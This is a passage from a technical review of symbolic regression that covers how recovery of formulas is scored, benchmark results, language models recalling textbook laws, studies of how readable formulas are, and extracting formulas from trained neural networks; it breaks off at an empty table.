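for some constants $c_0$ and $c_1 \neq 0$. An answer can therefore be off by a constant amount or a constant factor and still pass. The factor does little harm, since it is easy to fit afterwards. The constant amount can matter more. The equation $\dot{x} = x - 0.1xy + 20$ differs from the true rate for the hares by exactly 20, so it would count as a recovery, although it adds 20 hares a month to an empty valley.

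Algebra software can miss a correct answer when it checks whether the difference or ratio of the recovered and true formulas simplifies to a constant. For example, $\sqrt{a^3}$ and $a\sqrt{a}$ are equal for positive $a$ but not for negative $a$, so a program that doesn't know $a$ is positive will not treat them as equal. No program can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count unproved matches as failures. They also evaluate both formulas at 1,000 random points and check whether the difference or ratio stays constant. The two checks gave the same recovery rates, so they use the second, which is much faster.

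That numerical check is far stricter than requiring a high fit score. It tests every variable between −100 and 100, whatever range the training data covered, and allows little more than rounding error. At $x = 100$, the formulas $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$ give 10,000 and 10,004.6, a difference that slight noise would hide from a fit score, though the logarithm might be the scientifically interesting part. On one set of easy problems in *MOSAIC-SR*, a genetic programming method called SBP-GP reached 87.3% accuracy as judged by $R^2$ but recovered only 8.0% of the formulas.

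### Results by method and condition

Early developers tested their programs on formulas they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) introduced SRBench, a common set of 252 problems, some with known formulas and some from real data. Developers could tune their programs to these problems once they were public, so the organisers of competitions in 2022 and 2023 added new formulas. The 2025 edition of SRBench, described on Cava Lab's *SRBench* page, covers 25 methods. The accompanying paper, *Call for Action* (2025), compares the strongest methods in detail instead of naming a single winner.

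ERBench goes further and keeps its 1,000 test formulas secret. Developers download the numbers, run their own programs and submit formulas to a website, which shuffles the problems, rows and columns for every request and returns only overall scores. Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five methods with their default settings, plus ordinary linear regression for comparison:

| Method | Type | Recovery rate | Overlap with the true formula |
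|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | Genetic programming | 29% | 0.49 |
| gplearn | Genetic programming | 5% | 0.27 |
| Operon | Genetic programming | 0% | 0.13 |
| DSR | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0.28 |
| E2E | Pretrained transformer | 0% | 0.17 |
| Linear regression | Fixed form | 0% | 0.25 |

The last column is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sub-expressions that two formulas share by the number that appear in either. Kepler's $a \times \sqrt{a}$ contains $a$, $\sqrt{a}$ and $a \times \sqrt{a}$, while $a \times a$ contains $a$ and $a \times a$. They share only $a$, one of four distinct sub-expressions, so the index is 0.25. Kahlmeyer and colleagues take PySR's average of 0.49 to mean that its wrong formulas share about half their parts with the true ones, but that average includes the 29% it got right. If those scored close to 1, the wrong formulas average about 0.28, barely above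 linear regression's score.

Operon recovered none of the formulas, although Kunjir and colleagues got close fits from the same program. These results are consistent because a long formula can be very accurate without being the right one. Default settings may also hurt some methods more than others, so a method that scored zero here might still recover these formulas with other settings.

What limits PySR most is the length of the formula. On physics equations from the *Feynman Lectures*, it recovered nearly all of those with one to three operations and almost none with more than thirteen. The other conditions mattered less in these tests:

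- **Sample size.** On 40 of the Feynman equations, PySR recovered 96.5% from five data points per input variable, 98% from 20 and 100% from 80. A program that enumerates formulas, UDFS, recovered all of them even from five. It tries short formulas whether or not earlier guesses fitted well, so it depends less on the data to guide it.
- **Sampling distribution.** Recovery was up to about 10% higher when the inputs were spread evenly over their range than when they followed a more irregular distribution.
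- **Noise.** Recovery fell steadily as the noise increased.

The range of the inputs can also affect recovery. Kahlmeyer and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced points of $e^x - x^3$ from an interval ten units wide, slid the interval along the axis, and found that the recovery rates of two search methods changed with its position. This makes sense, because at $x = 15$ the cubic is only about a thousandth of the exponential, so a search guided by error gains little accuracy by including it. Three pretrained transformers recovered $x^2$ when the inputs resembled their pretraining data, but their success dropped sharply when the points moved outside that range.

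Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicArena*, compared more methods by a different route. They collected 664 problems, chose 50 to stand in for the whole set, and gave each of 15 methods three hours per run, with three runs per problem. These are seven of the 15, with scores out of 100:

| Method | Type | Fit within the training range | Fit outside it | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
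| iMCTS | Tree search | 78 | 73 | 42 |
| PySR | Genetic programming | 70 | 66 | 45 |
| FePySR | Hybrid | 60 | 55 | 48 |
| E2ESR | Pretrained transformer | 57 | 42 | 30 |
| LLM-SR | Language model | 43 | 33 | 36 |
| PyOperon | Genetic programming | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| DSO | Reinforcement learning | 39 | 34 | 43 |

The fit scores are logarithmic, so each tenfold reduction in error adds about seven points. The straight line for the planets, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, would score about 27. Kepler's law would score about 62 on the same data, because rounding in the measurements leaves some error.

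The symbolic score gives a correct formula 100, and a wrong one up to 50 for using similar operations, variables and tree structure. PySR's score of 45 therefore means that it recovered at most 45% of the formulas, and probably far fewer. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement of which formulas are equivalent. Still, comparing the columns shows that a better fit does not always come with a better symbolic score. DSO fits much worse than E2ESR within the training range but has a clearly better symbolic score, and FePySR has the best symbolic score of all 15 methods although three others fit better.

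Nine of the methods rank almost the same on the 50 problems as on the full 664, with rank correlations of 0.98 within the training range and 0.97 outside it. Zhang and colleagues checked this for rankings by fit, so the symbolic ranking may not hold as well. A ranking may also not hold on a scientist's own data. *cp3-bench* (2024), a testing tool for cosmology, was built partly because a method tuned on standard machine-learning problems may not be the best one for a physics problem.

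### Recovery or recall

Language models can reproduce many of the test formulas from memory, because the textbooks were probably in their training data. Given columns named rest mass, speed and speed of light, a model can write $m = m_0/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$ without using any of the data. *InsightSR* (2026), a system that uses a language model to guide the search, recovered 95% of the Feynman problems exactly. But *A-SR* (2026) cautions that exact recovery of a familiar law can mix search with memory, because variable names, units and problem descriptions all give the model clues.

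*LLM-SRBench* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, simply propose formulas for 100 Feynman problems and tracked the error as the proposals accumulated. The error dropped abruptly. A model inferring a formula from the data would be expected to improve more gradually, so the sudden drop suggests that Llama was reciting formulas it had memorized.

The benchmark that came out of this work has 239 problems in two groups. In the 111 problems of LSR-Transform, the developers rewrote known physical laws in less common forms. A problem of this kind could ask for the speed instead of the mass in the formula above, which gives

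$$v = c\sqrt{1 - \frac{m_0^2}{m^2}}.$$

One benchmark includes 111 problems that rewrite known laws in forms a reader is less likely to have seen. The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, add invented terms to models from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. In 2025 the best system recovered only 35 of the 111 rewritten laws, or 31.5%.

By October 2026 the rewritten laws had become much easier. The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, in 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), describes SRHarness, a framework from Tsinghua University in which a language model analyses data, fits constants and runs searches through a common set of tools. SRHarness also keeps a permanent record of the candidate formulas and the evidence for each, and manages when to continue, branch or restart. It recovered 93.69% of the rewritten laws. The developers then removed the scientific background and the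 meaning of the variables, so that the model saw only anonymous columns, and the rate fell to 72.97%. The percentages match whole numbers of the 111 problems:

| System | Language model | Names and context given | Names and context removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 104 | 81 |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 69 | 44 |
| Codex | DeepSeek-v4-flash | not reported | 23 |
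| Codex | GPT-5.5 | not reported | 76 |

SR-Scientist is an earlier system built for equation discovery, and Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent. Without the variable names, SRHarness solved 23 fewer problems and SR-Scientist solved 25 fewer. Both systems had evidently been getting help from the names, so rewriting a law does not hide it if the names remain. A model that recognises rest mass, mass and the speed of light can recall the usual formula and rearrange it in a few lines of algebra.

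However, the drop does not measure memorisation alone, because removing the names also removes information useful for ordinary scientific reasoning. A physicist who knows that a column holds masses can rule out formulas whose units don't match, which would help with an unknown law too. The model may also have relied on recall for some of the 81 remaining problems, since it could recognise a familiar form from the numbers, for example from an output that never exceeds a certain limit. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the full system recovered 79.28% of the anonymous problems in a separate experiment on the value of SRHarness's tools, which would make the drop 14 points instead of 21.

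Another comparison in the table gives better evidence about search. Codex and SRHarness used the same DeepSeek model, so they had the same textbook knowledge, but on the anonymous problems Codex recovered 23 laws and SRHarness recovered 81. Most of that gap must come from how the two systems worked with the data. The model matters too, since Codex recovered 76 laws with GPT-5.5.

### Invented equations

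Adding invented terms should prevent recitation more reliably than rewriting does. *InsightSR* gives an example of such an equation, for a quantity $A$ that changes over time:

$$\frac{k_z A^2}{1 + \beta A^4} - kA^2.$$

This equation is unlikely to appear in any textbook, but it is a weighted sum of only two terms, a form that suits sparse regression. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) examines how far a fixed candidate library can get on such problems. One of its libraries has ten candidates for each single variable, including $A^2$ but not the fraction. If a language model suggests the missing term, only three constants remain to be fitted, which takes little of the open-ended search that symbolic regression was meant to provide.

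*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) presents a method of this kind, which picks sets of terms from a pool proposed by the language model DeepSeek-V4. Its formulas were numerically accurate on 96.1% of the invented equations but on only 55.0% of the rewritten laws, which often have variables inside a root or a fraction that a sum of terms has trouble reproducing. On the invented equations, accuracy fell to 73.4% outside the training range, so some of the good fits came from wrong formulas or slightly wrong constants. SRHarness, with a newer DeepSeek model, later reached 95.52% within the range and 92.41% outside it. All of these percentages measure numerical accuracy, not recovery rate.

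Exact recovery may be an unfair demand on some of these problems, because no method can be expected to find a term that barely changes the output over the range of the data. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) therefore selected only problems in which deleting any one term and refitting the others leaves an error of more than a thousandth of the data's variation. It also required a formula of medium length for its field and informative data outside the training range. Only 12 of the 128 problems passed. The length requirement alone would exclude about half, and many of the rest have a term that makes little difference or extra data that are of little use.

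### What the tests take for granted

Benchmark problems usually include only the columns that appear in the formula, but scientists often have columns that turn out to be irrelevant. When *MOSAIC-SR* added irrelevant inputs to the easy problems, PySR's recovery rate fell from 60.0% to 20.0%, and the rate for DGSR, a neural method, fell from 36.7% to 3.3%. The paper's own program still recovered 74.0% of the easy problems, 54.5% of the medium ones and 31.2% of the hard ones.

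Irrelevant columns can be tested in this way, but a missing column is harder to test because the usual set-up assumes that none is missing. ERBench, for example, defines every output as a formula of the listed inputs plus random noise. The table of planets from several stars without the stars' masses does not fit that definition, since the spread in periods at a given distance is not random. Some newer benchmarks give the solver less information. *Unsatz* (2026) describes one of its simulated systems to the solver only as "a controlled ecological microcosm with 2 recorded population signals". It also lists other benchmarks that give the variables outright, such as NewtonBench, or hide them in some versions, such as PhysGym. Even a complete set of inputs and an exact match would not establish the mechanism, which MechBench, from the SRHarness team, and SysBio-SR test separately.

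Finally, every problem with a recovery score has a short true formula, because someone chose it before generating the data. A real dataset may not have one. The methods return a formula either way, and recovery rates don't measure how often they return a neat formula when no short true one exists. PySR recovered 29% of ERBench's formulas, so 71 of every 100 it returned were wrong. If only half of a scientist's datasets had a short true formula, and those were as hard as ERBench's, about 15 of every 100 formulas would be right, but PySR's benchmark score would still be 29%.

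## Whether people can read and check the formulas

Benchmarks compare a formula with a known answer, but a scientist with a new problem doesn't have one. The scientist can collect more data to test the formula, or read it and judge whether it makes sense. Being able to read the result is the main argument for using symbolic regression instead of a neural network, so it matters how well people can read and judge these formulas.

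### What a reader can do with a short formula

Suppose a search returns this formula for the number of hares that one lynx kills in a month:

$$g = \frac{\beta x}{1 + hx},$$

where $x$ is the number of hares, $\beta = 0.1$ and $h = 0.01$. The denominator accounts for lynxes getting full.

A reader can start by checking the units. The formula adds $hx$ to 1, so $hx$ must be a pure number. The unit of $h$ is therefore "per hare", and $1/h$ is a number of hares, here 100. A formula containing $1 + x$ would fail this check. But a fitted constant can be given whatever unit makes a sum work, so the check is most useful when the reader knows what the constants stand for.

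The reader can then check the extremes. With few hares, the denominator is close to 1 and a lynx kills about $0.1x$ hares. With a great many hares, the 1 hardly matters and $g$ approaches $\beta/h$, or 10 hares a month. The reader can also prove that $g$ never reaches 10, even for hare numbers that nobody has recorded, because $hx$ is always smaller than $1 + hx$.

The formula diverges only at $x = -100$, where the denominator is zero, and the number of hares can't be negative. If the fit had given $h = -0.01$, the formula would diverge at 100 hares, and a reader could reject it even if the data stopped at 60. One line of calculus shows that 1% more hares means about $1/(1 + hx)$ percent more kills, which is 0.5% at 100 hares and 0.25% at 300. If the search had returned $g + 2$, the reader would notice that the formula gives two kills per lynx per month even when there are no hares.

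A computer can do some of this for a neural network. It can calculate the slope at any point or plot the output over a range, and for small networks special software can prove bounds within a limited region. But nobody can tell from looking at the weights what the network would predict for a million hares.

For equations that describe change over time, Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *AutoSINDY*, add that an analyst can work out the equilibria by hand, test whether they are stable, and derive conserved quantities. All of this requires a short equation, and their experiments show how far from short a result can be. One of their test systems was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation:

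$$\dot{x} = y, \qquad \dot{y} = \mu(1 - x^2)y - x.$$

These equations need six operations when multiplied out. Basiri and Nicholson ran standard SINDy with a library of 50 polynomial and trigonometric terms on 160 simulated records, with noise ranging from none to 20% of each variable's standard deviation. The median result had 274 operations. The equations still predicted rates of change accurately on a new trajectory, with a median $R^2$ of about 0.99, so a fit score would not have revealed the problem. But when they were run forward in time, 31 of the 160 simulations crashed, and the median simulation was less accurate than a constant prediction of the average value.

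Their own method, AutoSINDy, uses PySR to generate candidate terms from random samples of the data, removes near-duplicates, and then uses sparse regression to select the final terms. Its equations had a median of eight operations, which is the count for the correct equation when the program writes out coefficients equal to one. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage standard SINDy because it used the same threshold for every system and noise level, and a user who adjusted the threshold might get a shorter equation.

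### The case for readable models, and what "readable" means

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticised the common practice of training a model that nobody can read and then fitting a simpler one to explain it. Rudin argued that if the explanation always agreed with the original, the original would be unnecessary, and if it sometimes disagrees, users can't tell when to rely on it. The same objection applies to a formula fitted to a neural network's behaviour, if the network stays in use. Rudin also disputed that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns mean something. For example, a short list of rules about age and criminal record predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

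Zachary Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people use "interpretable" for several different properties, two of which matter most for formulas. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it and reproduce its output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, constant and intermediate result has a meaning of its own. The lynx formula has both properties. At 100 hares it gives 5 kills, which most people can work out in their heads, and $1/h$ is the number of hares at which a lynx kills half its maximum. The six-constant polynomial that passes through all six planets is simulatable, because a person can evaluate it by hand, but not decomposable, because its constants mean nothing to an astronomer. Lipton also pointed out that a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network, so belonging to a "transparent"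 family guarantees neither property.

### Experiments with readers

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a formula helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some saw its constants, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its output. The formula had either two inputs or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions after rounding, so any differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

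In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-input version without its constants. On average, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's price.

The last two apartments had one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The formula overprices them because it adds to the price for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the constants corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In both experiments, people who saw all eight constants were worst at guessing the model's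 output and at estimating prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw any model, and seeing the constants no longer made them worse at correcting errors. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the constants made them worse again, but a warning that the apartment was unusual essentially removed the effect.

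The participants were lay people pricing one apartment after another, while a scientist checking a formula can deliberately look for inputs where it fails. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this to design their test cases. They saw that the large constant for bathrooms would make the formula overprice apartments with many of them. Their results suggest that a visible formula helps someone who is looking for errors but may not help someone who is only using it.

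Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested people on nonlinear formulas closer to those that symbolic regression returns. They generated 1,000 formulas at random and shared an online survey with university departments and on Reddit and Twitter. The 334 respondents each answered eight questions, giving 2,672 answers. Four questions tested simulatability, for instance by asking for the value of $(5x_1 + 1)/\cos(x_2 - 3.14)$ at $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 6.28$ (the correct choice was −41). The other four tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is bounded or always defined.

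Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence to get a readability score, and fitted a formula to it:

$$\text{readability} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and $n_c$ the number of times one of those is applied directly to another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of a variable lowers it by 4.1, and taking the sine of a square root lowers it by 8.6, even though a sine adds only one node and an extra variable adds two.

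These weights, which Virgolin and colleagues fitted to 73 groups of answers, explain only about half of the variation on held-out groups. When the team used the score in place of size in a genetic programming search on 13 datasets, the formulas were as accurate as those found using size, or more accurate, at the same point in the trade-off between error and readability.

Neither study involved people who knew the system being modelled. For SRBench++, an extension of the benchmark from Cava Lab, the organisers asked an infectious-disease expert to rate the competing programs' formulas for predicting COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. The expert saw each formula with its accuracy, size and plots of its predictions, and scored the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. The organisers combined this rating with accuracy and size into an overall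 score. The hybrid program uDSR won with 5.75, helped by a short formula that was linear except for one product of two variables. PySR came sixth of eight with 4.17.

This is weak evidence about readability because it relies on one person, who was also a co-author of the study and could see how accurate each model was. The organisers also acknowledge that an expert first has to decide what counts as interpretable, and that comparing every pair of models would take too long. Later researchers also can't repeat the rating on new programs the way they could recompute an error.

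### Is a shorter formula easier to use?

Most search programs use a formula's size as a proxy for its readability. The SRBench++ organisers object that $\sin(\sqrt{\cos x})$, which nests three functions, has only four nodes, while $\sin x + \cos x \times \sqrt{x}$ has eight but is easier to reason about. Virgolin's formula also rates the longer expression as more readable, at about 65 points against about 58.

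How hard a formula is to read also depends on what the reader wants to do with it. In *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) consider a task common in physics and risk scoring: finding how changing one input affects the output across a formula's whole range. Both $x\sqrt{y}$ and $\sqrt{x + y}$ have four nodes. In $x\sqrt{y}$, doubling $x$ doubles the output whatever $y$ is. In $\sqrt{x + y}$, doubling $x$ raises the output by 41% if $y$ is zero and by almost nothing if $y$ is very large, so no single statement describes the effect. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar propose measuring complexity by how hard this analysis is, and using that measure to limit the search.

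*Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, a 2026 conference paper, reports another defect that a formula's size doesn't reveal. Many short formulas that fit well greatly magnify rounding errors, while real physical equations usually don't. For example, $\sqrt{x + 1} - \sqrt{x}$ is 0.005 at $x = 10{,}000$, but rounding each root to five figures gives $100.00 - 100.00 = 0$. The equivalent expression $1/(\sqrt{x + 1} + \sqrt{x})$ has two more nodes but still gives 0.005 after the same rounding.

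An advantage of formula size as a measure is that it is easy to compute and users can adjust it. PySR users can give each operation its own complexity score, and Basiri and Nicholson prohibited nested sines and cosines. But users still have to know in advance which operations will be awkward for the task.

### Describing behaviour instead of finding an equation

A more radical objection is that many users don't need an equation at all. In *No Equations Needed*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) assume that people want an equation mainly to work out how the system behaves. A doctor planning doses needs to know when a drug's concentration peaks, how high it gets and how quickly it then falls. Their program, Semantic ODE, predicts these things directly. It describes a curve by its sequence of shapes, such as "rising ever more slowly, then falling", and by numbers such as the height of the peak,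 each as a function of the starting concentration.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar compared it with SINDy on drug-concentration curves, measuring the error up to time 1 and after it:

| Model | Error up to time 1 | Error after time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy, one term: $\dot{x} = -3.06xt$ | 0.222 | 0.024 |
| SINDy, two terms: $\dot{x} = 5.56 - 43.10xt$ | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| SINDy, up to 15 terms | 0.020 | 77.6 |
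| Semantic ODE | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Semantic ODE, final concentration set to 0 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The two-term equation shows that even a short formula can be hard to read. It predicts that the concentration eventually falls towards zero, roughly as $0.129/t$, because removal, $43.10xt$, becomes stronger with time. Seeing this takes some training in differential equations. To a reader without it, the equation may look absurd, because the constant 5.56 looks like a drug being added forever. With Semantic ODE, the user can read the final concentration directly. When it came out slightly wrong, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar set it to zero and retrained, which halved the later error.

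So far the method handles only one variable, and it cannot represent an oscillation that continues forever, so it could not describe the hares and lynxes. It also helps less with changes to the system itself, such as shooting half the lynxes, because a description of the usual cycle has no term for what the lynxes do. For choosing a dose within the range of the data, the description may well be better than an equation. It probably also suits the drug data better, because the underlying system has several variables but only the concentration was recorded, so there may be no short equation in that variable alone.

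### Many formulas fit almost equally well

Reading a formula is less informative if a slightly different search would have returned another one. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) describes 25 runs of PySR to find formulas for the movement of protons out of collisions between atomic nuclei. When several formulas had similar $R^2$ values, the researchers chose the simplest. If those were equally simple but their surfaces looked different, they chose the one closest to the surface from a neural network, which was generally more accurate and more consistent between runs. They broke any remaining tie by choosing the form that appeared in the most runs. Each rule is reasonable, but applying them in a different order could have led to a different published equation.

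Automatic rules don't fully solve the problem of choosing among formulas. *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* found that one rule for balancing accuracy against complexity helped on some datasets but was often unstable across datasets. Users can explore the alternatives with *rEGGression* or with the older program DataModeler, whose conclusions are based on a whole collection of formulas.

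Basiri and Nicholson report a case where the wrong formula is easy to read. One of their oscillators has a friction term proportional to $y \cos x$, where $x$ is position and $y$ is velocity. The training data contain only small swings, for which $\cos x$ is close to 1, so the term is hard to distinguish from $y$. AutoSINDy keeps the simpler of two nearly proportional terms, and in 118 of 160 runs it returned $y$. Of those 118 equations, 117 had an $R^2$ above 0.99 on a new trajectory. A reader would find nothing odd in them, because friction proportional to velocity is standard physics. But once $x$ passes about 1.57, $\cos x$ becomes negative, and the true term speeds the motion up instead of slowing it down.

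Rudin argues that if many models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a readable formula, but not a reason to believe that the simple one is true. It is better to keep several formulas and see where they disagree, as Bomarito and Leser do. For the oscillator, $y$ and $y \cos x$ agree on small swings and diverge on large ones, so a recording of larger swings would distinguish them.

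## Formulas extracted from trained neural networks

Researchers can also run symbolic regression on a trained neural network instead of on measurements. In this method, called symbolic distillation, they record the outputs that the network or one of its parts gives for many inputs, then search for a formula that gives the same outputs. Some researchers want to find a law of the system behind the data, and use the network to make the search manageable. Others want to know what the network itself computes. A formula can describe the system well and the network badly, or the reverse.

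### Forces from a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tried to recover known force laws from simulations of four or eight particles. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a network whose structure suits the problem. A graph network has a message function, which takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. It also has a node function, which takes one particle's properties and the sum of the messages sent to it, and outputs a prediction. Both are small neural networks, and the same two serve every particle.
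2. Train the network to predict accelerations while forcing it to pass on few numbers. In one version, a message has only as many numbers as space has dimensions. In another it has 100, but the training penalises their size, which drives most of them almost to zero.
3. Fit formulas to the parts. The team recorded the message number that varied most, for 5,000 pairs of particles, and gave it to Eureqa along with the masses, the charges, the distance $r$ and the separations $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$.
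4. Put the formulas in place of the network's functions and refit the constants to the original data.

The limit on the message matters because forces add. To predict accelerations for any number of particles, the sum of the messages has to do the work of the sum of the forces. If a message has exactly as many numbers as a force has components, each message must then be the force itself, with its components mixed in some fixed way. For springs of natural length 1 in two dimensions, the search returned a formula that simplifies to about

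$$(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

The first factor is the mixture of horizontal and vertical parts that this network happened to learn. The second is the spring law, which is zero at $r = 1$ and changes sign there.

The team tried four kinds of message on four force laws, each in two and three dimensions:

| Message | Laws recovered, out of 8 | Match with true force ($R^2$), 2D springs | Prediction error, 2D springs |
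|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no limit | 0 | 0.03 | 0.047 |
| 2 or 3 numbers | 8 | 1.00 | 0.046 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on size | 6 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| 100 noisy numbers, penalty on information | 4 | 0.88 | 1.7 |

The unlimited network predicts as well as the best of the others, so prediction error alone would not reveal that its messages look nothing like forces and yield no law.

The version with two or three numbers requires knowing the number of dimensions beforehand. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, avoided this by gradually removing message numbers during training. They recovered the right form for all eight message numbers they tested, with small flaws in two. They also explain why the gravity formulas contain the mass of the particle that pulls but not of the one being pulled. The network had learned accelerations, in which the pulled particle's mass cancels, instead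 of forces. The predictions are the same either way, so a reader who took the message for a force would be wrong by a factor of the pulled particle's mass.

### Why splitting the network helps

If the message function and the node function each require a search through a billion formulas, searching for them separately means trying two billion formulas, while searching for both at once means trying every combination, or $10^{18}$. Separate searches are possible only because the network supplies the values that pass between the two functions, which the measured data do not include. When Cranmer's team gave Eureqa the raw coordinates of six particles without a network, it returned a poorly fitting expression that used coordinates from only three of them.

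AI Feynman looks for such splits after training, but a person has to build them into the graph network, whose design assumes that forces act between pairs and add up. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had no such structure, and the force formulas they got from it changed from one sample to the next.

### The dark-matter formula

The same paper applied the procedure to a problem without a known answer. Dark matter, about 85% of all matter, gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the surroundings of a halo are, using a simulation with 215,854 halos. After training with the size penalty, only one of the 100 message numbers still varied noticeably. The formula that came out was

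$$\text{excess density} \approx k_1 + \frac{S}{k_2 + k_3 M}, \qquad S = \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \frac{k_4 + m}{k_5 + (k_6 r)^p},$$

where $M$ is the halo's own mass, $m$ a neighbour's mass, $r$ the distance to that neighbour, and $p$ and the $k$s are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a formula that the researchers designed by hand, which uses the total mass within a fixed distance.

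Although the new formula looks different from the hand-made one, it also in effect adds up the mass within a fixed distance. The fitted exponent $p$ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight falls from 99% of its maximum at a distance 20% below a certain radius to 2% at a distance 20% above it. This sharp edge may be partly due to the researchers smoothing the density before fitting it.

They also ran the procedure without the masses. The resulting formula used the relative speeds of neighbouring halos, which roughly indicate mass because heavier halos pull matter in faster. Its error was 0.120, about the same as the hand-made formula's.

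To test outside the training range, the team removed the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings and repeated the training and the search, which found a formula of the same form. The formula was less accurate than the network on the training halos (an error of 0.0811 versus 0.0634) but much more accurate on the excluded ones (0.0892 versus 0.142). This result comes from one simulation and one way of excluding data, so it doesn't establish that extracted formulas generally extrapolate better.

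Other researchers have since used the procedure on the recorded motions of the planets. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, using ten measured channels in place of the three variables. The network was more accurate on the trajectory it had trained on, but the extracted equations were more accurate on average over 200 new trajectories. Those equations trace the right shape but differ from Lorenz's, partly because the network learned its own coordinates for the three variables.

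### Networks made of one-input functions

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, take the splitting as far as it can go. In the design that Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *KAN* (2024), each connection has its own adjustable curve $\varphi$ in place of a single weight, and the units only add:

$$y_j = \sum_i \varphi_{j,i}(x_i).$$

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that one-input functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. For example, the term $xy$ for meetings between hares and lynxes equals $e^{\ln x + \ln y}$, so it can be built from two logarithms, a sum and an exponential.

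*Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (2026), an application to the stretching of elastic materials, describes the usual way to get a formula from a trained network. The researcher deletes unimportant connections, replaces each remaining curve with $\omega_1 f(\omega_2 z + \omega_3) + \omega_4$, where $f$ comes from a fixed list of standard functions, and then refits every $\omega$ in the network. This takes little searching because each curve has only one input.

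But training doesn't force the curves to resemble anything on the list. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that an accurate KAN may have no simple symbolic approximation, so it puts standard functions into the network during training. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) adds that a formula can match one curve well and still spoil the network's output. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025), the researchers accepted any replacement with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, a low threshold that even the straight line for the planets would meet.

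### Small networks that carry out algorithms

A transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, and MLP layers, which transform the numbers at each position separately. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a small transformer so that they could extract its computation afterwards. Each head copies one number from one position, and each piece of an MLP layer takes two numbers and outputs one. PySR then finds a formula for each piece, and a simple test identifies what each head copies, such as the previous item in the sequence.

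One task was to output 1 if the last two digits of a string of zeros and ones differ, and 0 if they match. The extracted program simplifies to

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1},$$

which is exactly right for zeros and ones. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were perfect on 20. Two more scored 98% and 99%, division by three scored 67%, and a simulated magnetic force scored 2%. An earlier method for recurrent networks, MIPS, was perfect on 21. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules PySR's ordinary operations can't express, so these rates apply to problems that suit the method.

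### Parts of language models

Tan and colleagues tried to replace MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 of them. Each layer takes 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for PySR. They therefore compressed the inputs to 32 blends and the outputs to 8, using a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and fitted one formula per output. They measured perplexity, which is 1 for a model that always predicts the next word with certainty and was about 10.8 for the original model. The table gives the increase when they replaced the layers that mattered least:

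| Layers replaced | By formulas | By compression, keeping the original layer | By nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
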